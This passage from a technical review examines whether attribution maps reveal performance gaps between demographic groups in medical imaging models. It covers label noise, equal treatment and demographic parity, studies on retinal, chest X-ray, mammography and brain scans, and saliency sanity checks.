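Retinopathy changes the appearance of the retina, so label shift and presentation shift fit it best. Under pure label shift with a yes-or-no label, the model in the retinal study would have had the same sensitivity in every group, because sensitivity counts only diseased patients, and those patients would look alike on average across groups. The measured gap rules this out, unless it arose by chance. If the label is the grade instead, sensitivity can differ because the mix of grades differs, but the calculation above shows that this is probably only part of the explanation.

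To measure how much of a gap a control variable explains, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to match one group's distribution of that variable, then compare the model's results for the reweighted population and the group. Suppose a model detects 62.5% of all diseased patients, half of whom have mild disease. In one group, it detects 80% of diseased patients, only 30% of whom have mild disease. Reweighting the whole population to 30% mild cases, while keeping the detection rates for mild and severe disease the same, raises the overall figure to 71.5%. Case mix then explains 9 points of the 17.5-point gap, and 8.5 remain.

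They tried this method on US census data, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. The features explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups in the income task than in the insurance task. For insurance, adding group membership as an input also improved predictions for nearly all groups, so people with the same features evidently had different chances of coverage depending on their group.

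Explaining a gap in this way doesn't show that the model is sound. Pfohl and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily poor model can pass the test under covariate shift. For example, a model might detect mild disease poorly because its training data contained few mild cases. Case mix would fully explain its lower sensitivity in a group with many mild cases, even though a better model could have reduced the gap.

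Controlling for the features is also uninformative when a patient's group can be predicted from them. If almost no image from one group resembles an image from another, there are no comparable patients, so any gap in error rates will be attributed to the features. Disease severity is a more useful control for medical images because every group has patients at each stage, though its usefulness depends on how accurately clinicians graded it.

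### Explanations do not use the true labels

Attribution methods don't use the true labels, so changing the labels while keeping the model and images the same can change the error rates but not the explanations.

In an extreme case, two groups each have 100 patients, and every patient in group A has a counterpart in group B with an identical image. The model gives both patients in a pair the same score, and any deterministic attribution method gives them the same explanation, with the same magnitudes. The true labels could still differ as follows.

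| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 30 |
| Diseased | 20 | 40 |
| Diseased and flagged | 18 | 24 |
| **Sensitivity** | 90% | 60% |
| **False-positive rate** | 15% | 10% |

The same evidence could produce different error rates if the images didn't contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. A faint dot might be an early lesion in one patient and harmless pigment in another, and the proportion of dots that are lesions could differ between groups. Real groups never have identical images, but the example shows that a better similarity measure or sharper attribution map can't solve the problem. Identical explanations can't guarantee identical error rates without a further assumption about the labels. It would be enough to assume that the images have the same distribution in both groups and that any given image implies the same probability of disease in both, but an auditor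 can't check this from explanations.

### When label quality differs between groups

Auditors usually rely on a clinician's reading, a laboratory result or the output of another program in place of the true labels. Any of these may be less accurate for some groups.

Parikh and colleagues measured this effect in the breast MRI study by comparing one model's outlines with two sets of reference outlines, one by expert radiologists and one by an automatic program. The program's outlines were worse for younger women. The gap in Dice score between the oldest and youngest groups was 0.040 against the experts' outlines and 0.056 against the program's, which is 40% larger. Both comparisons used the same model and images, so attribution maps could not have shown any difference. When the researchers trained a new model on the program's outlines, the new model's gap against the experts' outlines was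 0.066.

Wrong labels can also shift a decision threshold. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), Stanley, Mehta and colleagues trained models to identify dense breast tissue on mammograms. For one scanner manufacturer at a time, they mislabelled 30% of its patients in the second-highest of four density categories as not dense. They then chose the threshold that gave a 10% false-positive rate across all manufacturers on a separate validation set.

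The largest effect came from mislabelling patients scanned with Hologic machines, which supplied 89% of the images. With correct labels in the validation set, the model identified 89.8% of these patients' dense images, close to the 91.5% for a model trained without mislabelling. When the validation set was mislabelled in the same way, the model identified only 51.8%. Many dense images had high scores but were labelled "not dense", so they counted as false positives, and the threshold had to rise to bring the apparent false-positive rate down to 10%. The actual false-positive rate for Hologic images was then 1.2%. Changing the threshold does not change an image's score or attribution map, so the maps would be the same at either sensitivity.

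Errors in one group's training labels can also affect that group alone. Stanley and colleagues mislabelled images from Fujifilm machines, only 2.7% of the total. The true-positive rate for those images fell from 92.3% to 75.0%, even with correct labels in the validation set, while the other manufacturers' rates hardly changed. The model could tell the manufacturers' images apart perfectly, so it could learn a different rule for each. When the researchers instead assigned images to groups at random and mislabelled one group, the effect was much smaller and spread evenly across all groups.

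*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports similar results after mislabelling a quarter of one group's positive cases as negative. Performance fell significantly only in datasets where a model could predict group membership from the images with an AUC of about 0.9 or more. In the others, the second group's correct labels largely compensated for the errors.

*Cost-Sensitive Regularization for Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Eye Fundus Images* (2020) describes considerable label noise in the public version of EyePACS. If labeling errors were more common in one ethnic group, they could widen or narrow the measured gap. The retinal study's model detected about 140 of the 260 test images from Caucasian patients that were labeled as showing retinopathy. If 40 of the 120 it missed showed healthy eyes, its true sensitivity would be 140 out of 220, or 64% rather than 54%.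 Djoumessi and Berens used the grades supplied with the dataset, so their results can't show whether anything like this happened.

Finding such label errors usually requires a second, more accurate set of labels. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, try to avoid needing one by looking for places where a model's confident predictions differ from the labels it was trained on. They describe the results as proxy signals, and correcting a bias with their method still requires knowing which group has the cleaner labels.

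### Equal treatment implies demographic parity

Matching explanations can guarantee demographic parity if they are complete, but they can't guarantee equal error rates. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) define equal treatment as having the same distribution of feature contributions in every group. They measure the contributions with Shapley values and prove that equal treatment implies demographic parity.

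The proof has three steps:

1. A patient's Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output for that patient and its average output. The output is therefore the sum of the contributions plus a constant, and the constant is the same for everyone.
2. If the full set of contributions has the same distribution in both groups, then so does anything calculated from it by a fixed rule. Adding up the contributions is such a rule.
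3. The sum plus the constant, which is the model's output, therefore has the same distribution in both groups, as demographic parity requires. The model flags the same share of each group at any threshold.

A model can satisfy demographic parity without satisfying equal treatment. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that adds two features. In one group, the first feature follows a bell curve and the second is spread evenly over a range. In the other group, the distributions are swapped. The sum has the same distribution in both groups, so the model satisfies demographic parity, but it fails equal treatment because each feature's contributions are distributed differently in the two groups.

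Two groups can have the same distribution of contributions for each feature and still get different outputs, because the output depends on which contributions occur together. Suppose a model subtracts one feature from another, and each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In group A the two features are always equal, and in group B they always differ. Each feature's contributions have the same distribution in both groups, so a chart that compares the groups feature by feature, as many audits do, would show no difference. But the output is always 0 in group A, while in group B it is 1 half the time and −1 the other half. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags nobody in group A and half of group B.

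To test for equal treatment, Mougan and colleagues train a second model, called an inspector, to guess a person's group from the contributions. If the contributions have the same distribution in both groups, no inspector can achieve an AUC above 0.5. On US census income data, inspectors distinguished racial groups better using the contributions than using the predictions alone, as expected from the proof.

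An AUC of 0.5 doesn't prove equal treatment, though, because the inspector may be too simple to detect a difference. The paper's main experiments use logistic regression as the inspector. In the subtraction example, it could never do better than 0.5, because the group depends on whether the two features agree, and a weighted sum of the contributions can't capture that.

The first step of the proof fails if the explanations are rescaled so that every map sums to one, because the sum no longer gives the model's output. Suppose everyone in group A has contributions of 2, 1 and 1, and everyone in group B has 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Their rescaled explanations would be identical, but a model with a threshold of 3 would flag all of group A and none of group B. Class activation maps may not sum to the output even before rescaling, since they often leave out negative evidence.

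In the retinal study, the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity in each group imply that the model flagged about 38% of images from patients of Indian origin and 12% of those from Caucasian patients. Because these shares differ, complete contributions could not have had the same distribution in the two groups. Much of the difference is appropriate, since retinopathy was two and a half times as common in the Indian-origin images. But it means the high consistency scores don't show that the model's evidence was the same in both groups. The scores measure where the evidence was, and its strength must have differed.

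### Equal treatment does not give equalized odds

Suppose a model satisfies equal treatment and flags 30% of each group, but the disease affects 20% of group A and 40% of group B. In group A, the model could flag every diseased patient, plus healthy patients making up 10% of the group. In group B, even if every flagged patient were diseased, the model would detect only 30 of every 40 cases, so its sensitivity cannot exceed 0.75.

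In fact, no useful model can equalize error rates under these conditions. If both groups had the same true-positive rate t and the same false-positive rate p, the shares flagged would be

- group A: 0.2t + 0.8p = 0.3
- group B: 0.4t + 0.6p = 0.3

Subtracting one equation from the other gives t = p, so both must be 0.3. The model would then flag healthy and diseased patients equally often, which is no better than choosing patients at random. The same algebra applies whenever prevalence differs between groups, so equal treatment rules out equalized odds for any model that performs better than chance.

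Mougan and colleagues give anonymous peer review as an example of where equal treatment is appropriate, because a paper's merits should count the same whatever country its author comes from. They don't propose equal treatment as a way to equalize errors. They also see an advantage in not needing labels, since true outcomes are often unavailable once a model is in use. But the main harm in screening is missed disease, which can't be measured without labels.

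A stricter condition would guarantee equal error rates. If complete contributions had the same distribution among diseased patients in every group, the three steps of the proof would hold for just those patients, and sensitivity would be equal. If the same were true of healthy patients, the false-positive rates would be equal too. But an auditor would need the true labels to separate diseased patients from healthy ones, and could use those labels to count the missed cases directly.

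### Large differences can cancel out

Groups can also differ much more in contributions than in outputs. In the equation that Özbulak and colleagues derived for networks with a linear last layer, the gap in average scores is the signed sum of the gaps in average contributions, so positive and negative gaps can offset each other.

Their cancellation ratio measures how much of the difference disappears in this way. If dₖ is the gap in the average contribution of feature k between a group and all patients with the same true condition, then

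C = 1 − |Σ dₖ| / Σ |dₖ|

The ratio is 0 if all the gaps point in the same direction and 1 if they cancel completely. For instance, gaps of 0.5, −0.3 and −0.1 add up to 0.1, but their absolute values add up to 0.9. The ratio is 1 − 0.1/0.9, or 0.89, so 89% of the difference in contributions does not show up in the average score. The ratio can be low even when the groups' average scores differ widely. If only one feature had a gap, of 0.9, the ratio would be 0 and the average scores would differ by 0.9.

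Özbulak and colleagues then tested whether reducing the gaps in contributions would also make error rates more equal. They used skin-lesion photographs to compare women and men, and retinal scans for glaucoma to compare Asian, Black and White patients. Training normally penalizes a model for wrong predictions. The researchers added a penalty for differences between groups in the model's outputs, a penalty for differences in average contributions, or both. They tried three existing output penalties (MeanEodd, Fairret and DiffEodd) and varied the strength of each penalty, which gave 96 settings. They trained five models per setting on each dataset, for a total of 960 models.

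Adding the contribution penalty to each output penalty improved a summary measure of the best available trade-offs between accuracy and equal error rates. The improvement ranged from 1.5% to 10.6% across the six comparisons. All six 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, three of them only narrowly.

They also looked for the setting with the most equal error rates among those that lost little accuracy. The table shows the results. The error gap is the equalized odds difference, which measures how much the true-positive and false-positive rates differ between groups.

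| Dataset | Output penalty | Error gap, output penalty only | Error gap, both penalties | Cancellation, output penalty only | Cancellation, both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | MeanEodd | 5.5 points | 4.2 points | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Skin lesions | Fairret | 5.9 points | 3.8 points | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Skin lesions | DiffEodd | 6.0 points | 3.7 points | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Glaucoma | MeanEodd | 8.3 points | 6.1 points | 0.73 | 0.46 |
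| Glaucoma | Fairret | 8.3 points | 7.2 points | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Glaucoma | DiffEodd | 7.2 points | 6.6 points | 0.83 | 0.44 |

The error gap shrank by 9–39%, while balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, changed by at most 0.4 points. The total difference in contributions fell by 43–82%, proportionally more than the error gap in every comparison.

The search may have exaggerated the benefit. Each output penalty alone had five settings, while each combination had 25. The researchers picked the settings in the table using the test data, so the combinations had five times as many chances to do well by luck. The comparison of overall trade-offs has a similar problem, because a larger set of models is more likely to contain a good one. It would be fairer to choose the settings on separate data and try the same number for each method.

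Unlike an ordinary audit of explanations, the experiment's contribution penalty relies on labels, because it compares patients with the same true condition, and it uses contributions at their original strength. The rescaled maps in the retinal study lacked both kinds of information. Even so, the penalty compares only average contributions, which is not enough to guarantee equal sensitivity. The equation is exact only when the last layer is linear, and the researchers tested it on just two yes-or-no tasks.

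## When do explanations differ along with performance?

Explanations and performance sometimes differ between the same groups. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026) report both kinds of difference between women and men for a model that detects pneumonia. They used 26,684 public chest X-rays from the RSNA Pneumonia Detection Challenge and set aside 1,000 for testing. For each sex, the test set held 250 images with pneumonia and 250 without, so a difference in prevalence could not cause a gap. They trained the same network five times, averaged its probabilities and applied one threshold to everyone.

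| | Men | Women | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.882 | 0.837 | 0.045 (0.002 to 0.091) |
| Sensitivity | 82.0% | 80.0% | 2.0 points (−4.9 to 9.0) |
| Specificity | 78.0% | 70.7% | 7.3 points (0.6 to 14.5) |

The gap is mainly in false alarms. The model flagged 73 of the 250 women without pneumonia, compared with 55 of the 250 men. The intervals for the differences in AUC and specificity narrowly exclude zero, while the interval for the difference in sensitivity includes it.

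Haupt and colleagues then made a Grad-CAM map for every test image and used a separate program to outline the lungs. They calculated the fraction of each map's total value that fell inside the outline.

| Images | Men | Women | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.7% | 60.8% | 3.9 (1.6 to 6.4) |
| Pneumonia, flagged | 61.8% | 58.3% | 3.5 (−1.2 to 8.2) |
| Pneumonia, missed | 62.8% | 60.6% | 2.2 (−2.7 to 7.1) |
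| No pneumonia, not flagged | 71.5% | 68.1% | 3.3 (0.7 to 6.1) |
| No pneumonia, flagged | 48.9% | 42.0% | 6.9 (−1.6 to 15.3) |

The share inside the lungs was lowest for women's false alarms, and women had more false alarms than men. This may be because something outside the lungs triggers false alarms more often in women. But there were only 128 false alarms, and the interval for the difference between the sexes includes zero. The interval excludes zero only for the overall difference and for healthy patients whom the model classified correctly.

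False alarms had the lowest share of attribution inside the lungs among men too. They are best compared with correctly flagged cases, because both kinds of map explain a prediction of pneumonia. The share was 16 points lower for false alarms in women and 13 points lower in men. Some drop is unsurprising, because in a false alarm there is no pneumonia in the lungs for the map to mark. The result links false alarms with attribution outside the lungs in both sexes, but it is weaker evidence about why women had more false alarms.

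### Lung size

Women's smaller lungs could produce part or all of the difference between the sexes. If a map carried no information and was spread evenly over the image, the share of it inside the lungs would equal the fraction of the image that the lungs fill. Haupt and colleagues describe no correction for this.

*Sex matters*, a review of sex differences in computational models of the body, reports that men's lungs are about 10–12% larger than women's, though the difference is smaller between people of the same height. Park, Joo and Lee (2018), in *Radiological Measurements of Lung Field Size in Normal Korean*, measured the chest X-rays of 496 healthy adults. The right lung was 292 mm long in men and 251 mm in women, and the chest was 294 mm wide in men and 284 mm in women. Multiplying length by width suggests that the lungs cover about 20% more area on a man's X-ray.

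Suppose the lungs fill 30% of the image in men and 25% in women. An evenly spread map would then give a difference of 5 points, more than the 3.9 points that Haupt and colleagues found. A fairer measure, similar to the one Jaheen used for breast lesions, compares the amount of attribution per pixel inside and outside the region:

- men: (0.647 / 0.30) / (0.353 / 0.70) = 4.3
- women: (0.608 / 0.25) / (0.392 / 0.75) = 4.7

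On these assumptions, the maps would be slightly more concentrated in the lungs for women than for men. The true fractions may be closer, because radiographers narrow the X-ray beam for smaller patients. Haupt and colleagues could calculate the correction directly, since they had a lung outline for every test image.

Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. Haupt and colleagues note that they often spread beyond the relevant structure, onto ribs or the edge of the image. A smaller lung has more edge relative to its area, so more of this spillover falls outside it, even if the model relies on the lungs equally in both sexes. But lung size can't easily explain why the share was 16 points lower for women's false alarms than for their correctly flagged cases, since both figures come from women.

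### Possible causes of the gap between women and men

Haupt and colleagues suggest breast shadows, other soft tissue, body build and effects at the image border as possible causes of the difference in the maps. They did not test any of these, and they describe the difference as a reason to form hypotheses rather than evidence of a shortcut. They say that testing a cause would require manipulating the images, for example by masking a region.

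In an earlier study, *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) examined the hypothesis that breast tissue leaves the lungs underexposed and so makes the model less accurate for women. Relative performance for women and men varied strongly between two large chest X-ray collections, NIH and CheXpert. They concluded that the main cause was specific to each dataset, not a basic physical difference between the sexes. The pneumonia images came from the NIH collection, so a dataset-specific cause is plausible there too.

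*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) traced one such cause in models that detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The researchers used slice discovery, which searches for groups of images on which a model does unusually well or badly, and the results pointed to chest drains, the tubes used to treat a collapsed lung. In CheXpert, performance differed significantly between women and men with the natural distribution of drains (p < 0.001), but not when the researchers made drains equally common in both sexes (p > 0.1).

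A drain is a distinct object, so an attribution map could show that the model relies on it. But much of a drain often lies over the lung on an X-ray, and attribution to that part would count toward the share inside the lungs. An auditor would have to suspect the drains first and then outline them separately.

### Reducing the false-alarm gap

Haupt and colleagues also trained a second version of the pneumonia model to reduce the gap. Every training batch contained equal numbers of women and men with and without pneumonia. They attached a small network to predict the patient's sex from the model's internal features, and trained the model to make that prediction fail.

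| Out of 250 patients | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 55 | 63 | 73 | 69 |
| Pneumonia cases detected | 205 | 215 | 200 | 201 |

The difference in false alarms between women and men fell from 18 patients to 6. Women had four fewer and men had eight more, so two-thirds of the narrowing came from worse results for men. The sensitivity gap grew from 2.0 to 5.6 points because the new version detected ten more cases in men but only one more in women.

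These changes are uncertain because the interval for each gap after retraining includes zero, and the researchers give no intervals for the changes themselves. They don't describe the new model as fairer overall, since a screening service might care more about missed pneumonia and a clinic more about unnecessary antibiotics.

The main article gives the share of attribution inside the lungs only for the original model. If the share had risen for women as their false alarms fell, the link between the two would be more convincing.

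### Brain scans of Black and White children

In *Fairness-related performance and explainability effects in deep learning models* (2022), Stanley, Wilms and colleagues trained a network to predict sex from brain MRI scans of 4,547 children aged 9 or 10 and found a link between its explanation maps and its performance.

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Boys classified correctly | 81.1% | 90.3% |
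| Girls classified correctly | 89.3% | 86.5% |

The model classified Black children as girls more often than White children, among both boys and girls. It misclassified 18.9% of Black boys as girls, compared with 9.7% of White boys. Only the difference between the boys was statistically significant.

The average attribution maps also differed between the four groups, in brain regions that earlier research had linked to puberty. Average pubertal development scores differed by race too, in both boys and girls. A plausible explanation is that the model takes signs of brain maturity as evidence that a child is a girl, because girls tend to enter puberty earlier. It would then misclassify more boys in any group that matures earlier.

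*Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* supports part of this explanation. It used brain scans of 674 people aged 12 to 21. The girls were further along in puberty than the boys of the same age. An ordinary network predicted sex correctly for 90.3% of the whole group, but accuracy fell to 87.3% in a subset chosen so that puberty did not differ between the sexes.

The maps were useful here because they highlighted particular brain regions and the study had separate measurements of puberty, a likely cause of the errors. Still, the maps can't prove that puberty was the cause. Puberty changes the brain itself, so the maps could differ in those regions even if the model were equally accurate for every group.

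### A bias that researchers planted

With real scans, researchers rarely know what caused a gap in performance. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, avoided this problem by creating 2,002 synthetic brain scans. They represented disease as a change in the shape of the left insula, a region deep in the side of the brain. They also altered a second region in 70% of the diseased scans and 30% of the healthy ones, so a model could use that alteration as a shortcut for recognizing disease.

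In one version of the data, the altered region was right beside the diseased one. In another, it was on the opposite side of the brain. A third version, used as a baseline, was identical except that it had no second alteration.

The shortcut raised the model's overall accuracy from 84.8% to 87.7% when the altered region was near the disease. But the model then detected 93.9% of diseased scans with the alteration and only 73.5% of those without it. It also falsely flagged 26.8% of healthy scans with the alteration, compared with 7.8% of those without it.

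The researchers averaged the attribution maps of ten correctly classified scans from each group. For diseased scans with the alteration, the maps highlighted both the diseased region and the altered region, and the altered region received a larger share of the attribution than it did in the baseline model. The researchers then tried three ways to remove the bias. Reweighting gives rare combinations of disease and alteration more weight in training. Unlearning retrains the network until it can no longer detect which scans have the alteration. The third method trains a separate model for each group.

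The table shows how many points the planted alteration added to the gap between the groups, compared with the same method applied to scans without it.

| Method | Sensitivity, near | False-positive rate, near | Sensitivity, far | False-positive rate, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 20.3 | 17.4 | 11.9 |
| Reweighting | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Unlearning | 12.2 | 15.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
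| Separate models | −2.3 | −1.5 | −3.1 | −1.5 |

The maps followed the same pattern. Attribution in the altered region returned to about the baseline level with reweighting but remained higher with unlearning, which left part of the gap. This is stronger evidence than a single comparison between groups because the maps and the gap changed together when the researchers removed a known cause.

However, the separate models show that the maps can miss a gap. With the alteration near the disease, these models' sensitivity still differed by about 21 points between groups and their false-positive rate by about 17, even though their attribution in the altered region was also close to the baseline. The gap was just as large when the researchers trained separate models on scans without any alteration.

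The gap came from the mix of training cases. About 70% of the scans in one group were diseased and about 30% in the other, so one model tended to classify scans as diseased and the other as healthy. Within each group, either every scan had the alteration or none did, so relying on it would not have helped the model recognize disease. The attribution was therefore reassuring despite the gap of about 20 points.

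### Why a planted bias is a favourable test

Stanley and colleagues could measure attribution in the altered region because they had chosen that region themselves, whereas a hospital would have to search the whole image for an unknown cause.

The alteration was also confined to one region, separate from the disease. Many differences between real groups of images, such as contrast, sharpness or exposure, are more diffuse. These can change the model's score without shifting attribution to a different region. A shortcut can also overlap the diseased area, and a map can't separate the two there.

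The baseline also made interpretation easier, because the same simulated people appeared with and without the alteration, and the researchers had matched disease severity and general brain shape between groups. An auditor with real patients has no unaltered copy of them for comparison and must decide whether a difference in the maps comes from the model, the anatomy or the case mix.

Finally, the researchers planted only one bias, and it was strong enough to change error rates by 12 to 22 points. They acknowledge that real images contain many interacting biases and that they tested only one kind of network. The result shows that attribution maps can detect this kind of cause, but not how often they would do so in practice.

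### More comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on photographs of faces. They trained a network to recognize smiling on photographs chosen so that neckties and smiles were correlated to varying degrees. They then measured how much of each saliency map fell inside a rectangle drawn around the usual position of a necktie.

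Methods that retrained the network or removed the necktie from its internal features generally moved attribution out of the rectangle and made error rates more equal. Changing the decision threshold did not change the maps, so an auditor who compared only the maps could detect the other corrections but not this one. This was another favourable test, since the researchers knew what the shortcut was and roughly where it would appear.

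The mammography study combines real disease with marked lesions. Jaheen found an average AUC of 0.755 for dense breasts and 0.820 for non-dense ones. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or close to the cancer in 44% of images of dense breasts and 58% of images of non-dense breasts. As with lung size, part of this difference came from the images rather than the model.

Two controls suggest that the classifiers also contributed. When Jaheen replaced their trained weights with random ones, the Grad-CAM difference disappeared. Jaheen also filled in each lesion with surrounding tissue and compared the drop in malignancy score with the drop from filling in other parts of the breast. The score depended less on the lesion in dense breasts, even after adjustment for case mix, although the interval for the adjusted difference came close to zero. The second control doesn't use an attribution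 map, so it independently supports a difference in the evidence the classifiers used.

*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) compares the internal features of a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, instead of places in the image. The researchers checked whether the most influential features pushed the score in the same direction in each demographic group. They also found unequal performance, especially by race. But an internal feature has no name or anatomical location, so a clinician can't tell from a reversed direction what to investigate.

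*Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Neufang, Akhrif and Beyan, 2026) gives weaker evidence. It used tabular data from 757 people to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from mild cognitive impairment. Before the data were corrected for sex bias, the features with statistically significant contributions were entirely different for women and men. After the correction, several were the same. But this comparison used only eight patients, chosen because the correction had changed their diagnosis from wrong to right.

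The original model also had little measurable bias. Its equalized odds difference was −0.036 (interval −0.19 to 0.13), so the features differed between the sexes without a clear gap in error rates.

### Named regions and whole-map scores

The designs differ in ways that affect what they can detect.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Images the model got wrong | Likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
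| Djoumessi and Berens, retina | Whole average maps | Excluded | Unknown |
| Haupt and colleagues, pneumonia | Share inside the lungs | Included | Unknown |
| Jaheen, mammography | Attribution on the marked lesion | Included | Partly case mix |
| Stanley and colleagues, synthetic brains | Share inside the altered region | Excluded | Planted, in one region |

A whole-map score can hide a clear difference in a named region. Suppose a map had two squares, one for the lungs and one for everything else. The averages from the pneumonia study would be (0.647, 0.353) for men and (0.608, 0.392) for women. These maps would score 0.999 on the retinal study's consistency measure, using its published formula with base-2 logarithms. The averages for false alarms, which differed by 6.9 points, would score 0.997. By this measure, the groups' explanations are nearly identical, yet the interval for the overall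 difference inside the lungs excludes zero.

The score falls much more when attribution moves to an area that otherwise has none. Suppose a model puts 50% of its attribution on the disease and none on a hospital's label in one group, but 40% on the disease and 10% on the label in the other. If the maps are otherwise identical, they score 0.95. The same 10-point shift between the lungs and the rest of the image would lower the score by less than 0.01. A whole-map score may therefore detect a distinct shortcut but miss a modest shift between areas that the model uses in both groups.

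Measuring the share of an explanation inside a named region can also miss differences between groups. If the model relied on the lower lungs in men and the upper lungs in women, the share inside the lungs would stay the same, but a whole-map score could detect the difference. The auditor also has to choose the region in advance, and a poor choice can hide the cause, as happened with the chest drains.

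Excluding errors doesn't always hide a bias. Stanley and colleagues found the planted shortcut in correctly classified scans, where it had helped the model reach the right answer. Excluding errors is a bigger problem when the performance gap consists of missed cases, as in the retinal study. Including errors helped Haupt and colleagues connect the maps to false alarms, but left them with small groups and wide intervals.

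### When a gap becomes visible

Attribution maps seem most likely to reveal a gap when the model relies on a specific region separate from the disease and the auditor measures that region directly. A comparison model without the suspected bias, or a correction for the region's size, then helps show whether the difference comes from the model. The maps are much less likely to reveal a gap caused by a threshold, the mix of training cases, or weaker evidence in the same region.

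This inference rests on few studies. The clearest results come from artificial biases, and each real example has another possible explanation, such as lung size, puberty or case mix. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review that includes models for predicting difficult airways, recommends checking whether attribution maps differ between demographic groups and notes that researchers have not routinely done so. Studies may also be easier to publish when maps and performance differ together than when the maps show nothing, so the published examples could exaggerate how often maps expose a performance gap.

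## Are explanations equally accurate for every group?

Attribution maps can match between groups because they depend more on the images than on the model. For example, an edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. On retinal photographs, it would trace the blood vessels and optic disc in every ethnic group, so the groups' average maps would probably look very similar. Those maps would contain no information about how a model detects retinopathy.

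### Randomization tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some attribution methods produce maps that closely resemble the output of an edge detector. They designed two tests to check whether a method's maps depend on what the model has learned.

One test replaces the model's trained weights with random ones. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its maps should differ greatly from the trained model's. If they barely differ, the maps must depend mostly on the image. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the layers one after another, from the output back towards the image, and compared each new map with the original.

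The other test retrains the network on shuffled labels. A large network can memorize those labels, but it does no better than chance on new images. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanations stayed the same with the random diagnoses, the original explanations could not have explained any relationship between scans and diagnoses.

Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomized.

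The map from integrated gradients, a method that multiplies gradients by pixel values, still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. But the signs of the values changed, so the correlation with the original map fell to about zero for signed values while staying high for absolute values. An audit that converts all contributions to absolute values before comparing groups could therefore discard the information that depends most on the model.

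Whether a saliency method passes a sanity check also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that each contained a digit and a shape, and trained one model to recognize the digit and another to recognize the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this modified test because its maps highlighted whichever object determined the label.

In the retinal study, the equivalent control would be to calculate the consistency score for a network with random weights. If that network also scored about 0.90, the trained model's high score would not be evidence that it relied on the same signs of disease in every group. Passing this test would be only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and mark the wrong part of the image both times.

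### Comparing maps with marked disease

Researchers can also compare maps with regions that experts have marked. Radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and some of these outlines are publicly available as CheXlocalize. Seven common attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, located the findings less accurately overall than a second group of radiologists did. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, so a demographic group whose lesions tend to be smaller may receive less accurate maps.

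When a map matches the outline poorly, the map may misrepresent the model, or it may correctly show that the model relies on something other than the disease. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) separates the two by editing the marked region of each X-ray and keeping that region as a reference only if the edit shows that it drives the model's prediction.

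This filter makes the reference more trustworthy, but it would complicate a comparison between groups because it removes the cases in which the model ignored the disease, and these may be more common in one group. An auditor who used it would need to report how many cases it removed from each group.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applies three tests to models that interpret chest X-rays:

- Does the map overlap the marked region more than it overlaps control boxes placed elsewhere or given a random size?
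- Does it match the radiologists' outlines in CheXlocalize?
- Does the prediction change when the researchers cover the patches that the map ranks highest?

The classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all three tests, while every vision-language model in the study, which processes both images and text, failed at least one. Passing the tests doesn't make each prediction reliable. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* that a plausible map can accompany an incorrect prediction.

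The best attribution method also depends on the network and the type of image. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 methods on everyday photographs and ten medical datasets, using six measures, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. On a ResNet-50, the network in the retinal study, Grad-CAM's average rank (1 is best) was 2.7 for everyday photographs but 7.8 for CT scans. The top method overall differed across the three networks tested. The study used only correctly classified images, so its rankings may not hold for missed cases.

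### Measuring a fidelity gap

Fidelity is easiest to define when the explanation is itself a model. A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that imitates the predictions of a complex one. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* defines its fidelity as

fidelity = (1/N) Σ L(B(xᵢ), E(xᵢ))

where B is the complex model, E is the surrogate, xᵢ is the data for person i, and L measures how well the two outputs agree. If L is 1 when they give the same decision and 0 when they don't, fidelity is the share of people for whom they agree. The true outcomes don't appear in the formula, so a surrogate can have perfect fidelity to a model that is often wrong.

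The paper measures the fidelity gap in two ways. The maximum gap from the average is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity for the group with the lowest fidelity. The mean gap between groups is the average absolute difference in fidelity over all pairs of groups.

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the model for 95% of the 900 people in group A and 75% of the 100 people in group B. Its overall fidelity is 93%, so group B's gap from the average is 18 points and the gap between groups is 20. If the groups were the same size, overall fidelity would be 85% and group B's gap from the average would be only 10 points, but the gap between groups would still be 20.

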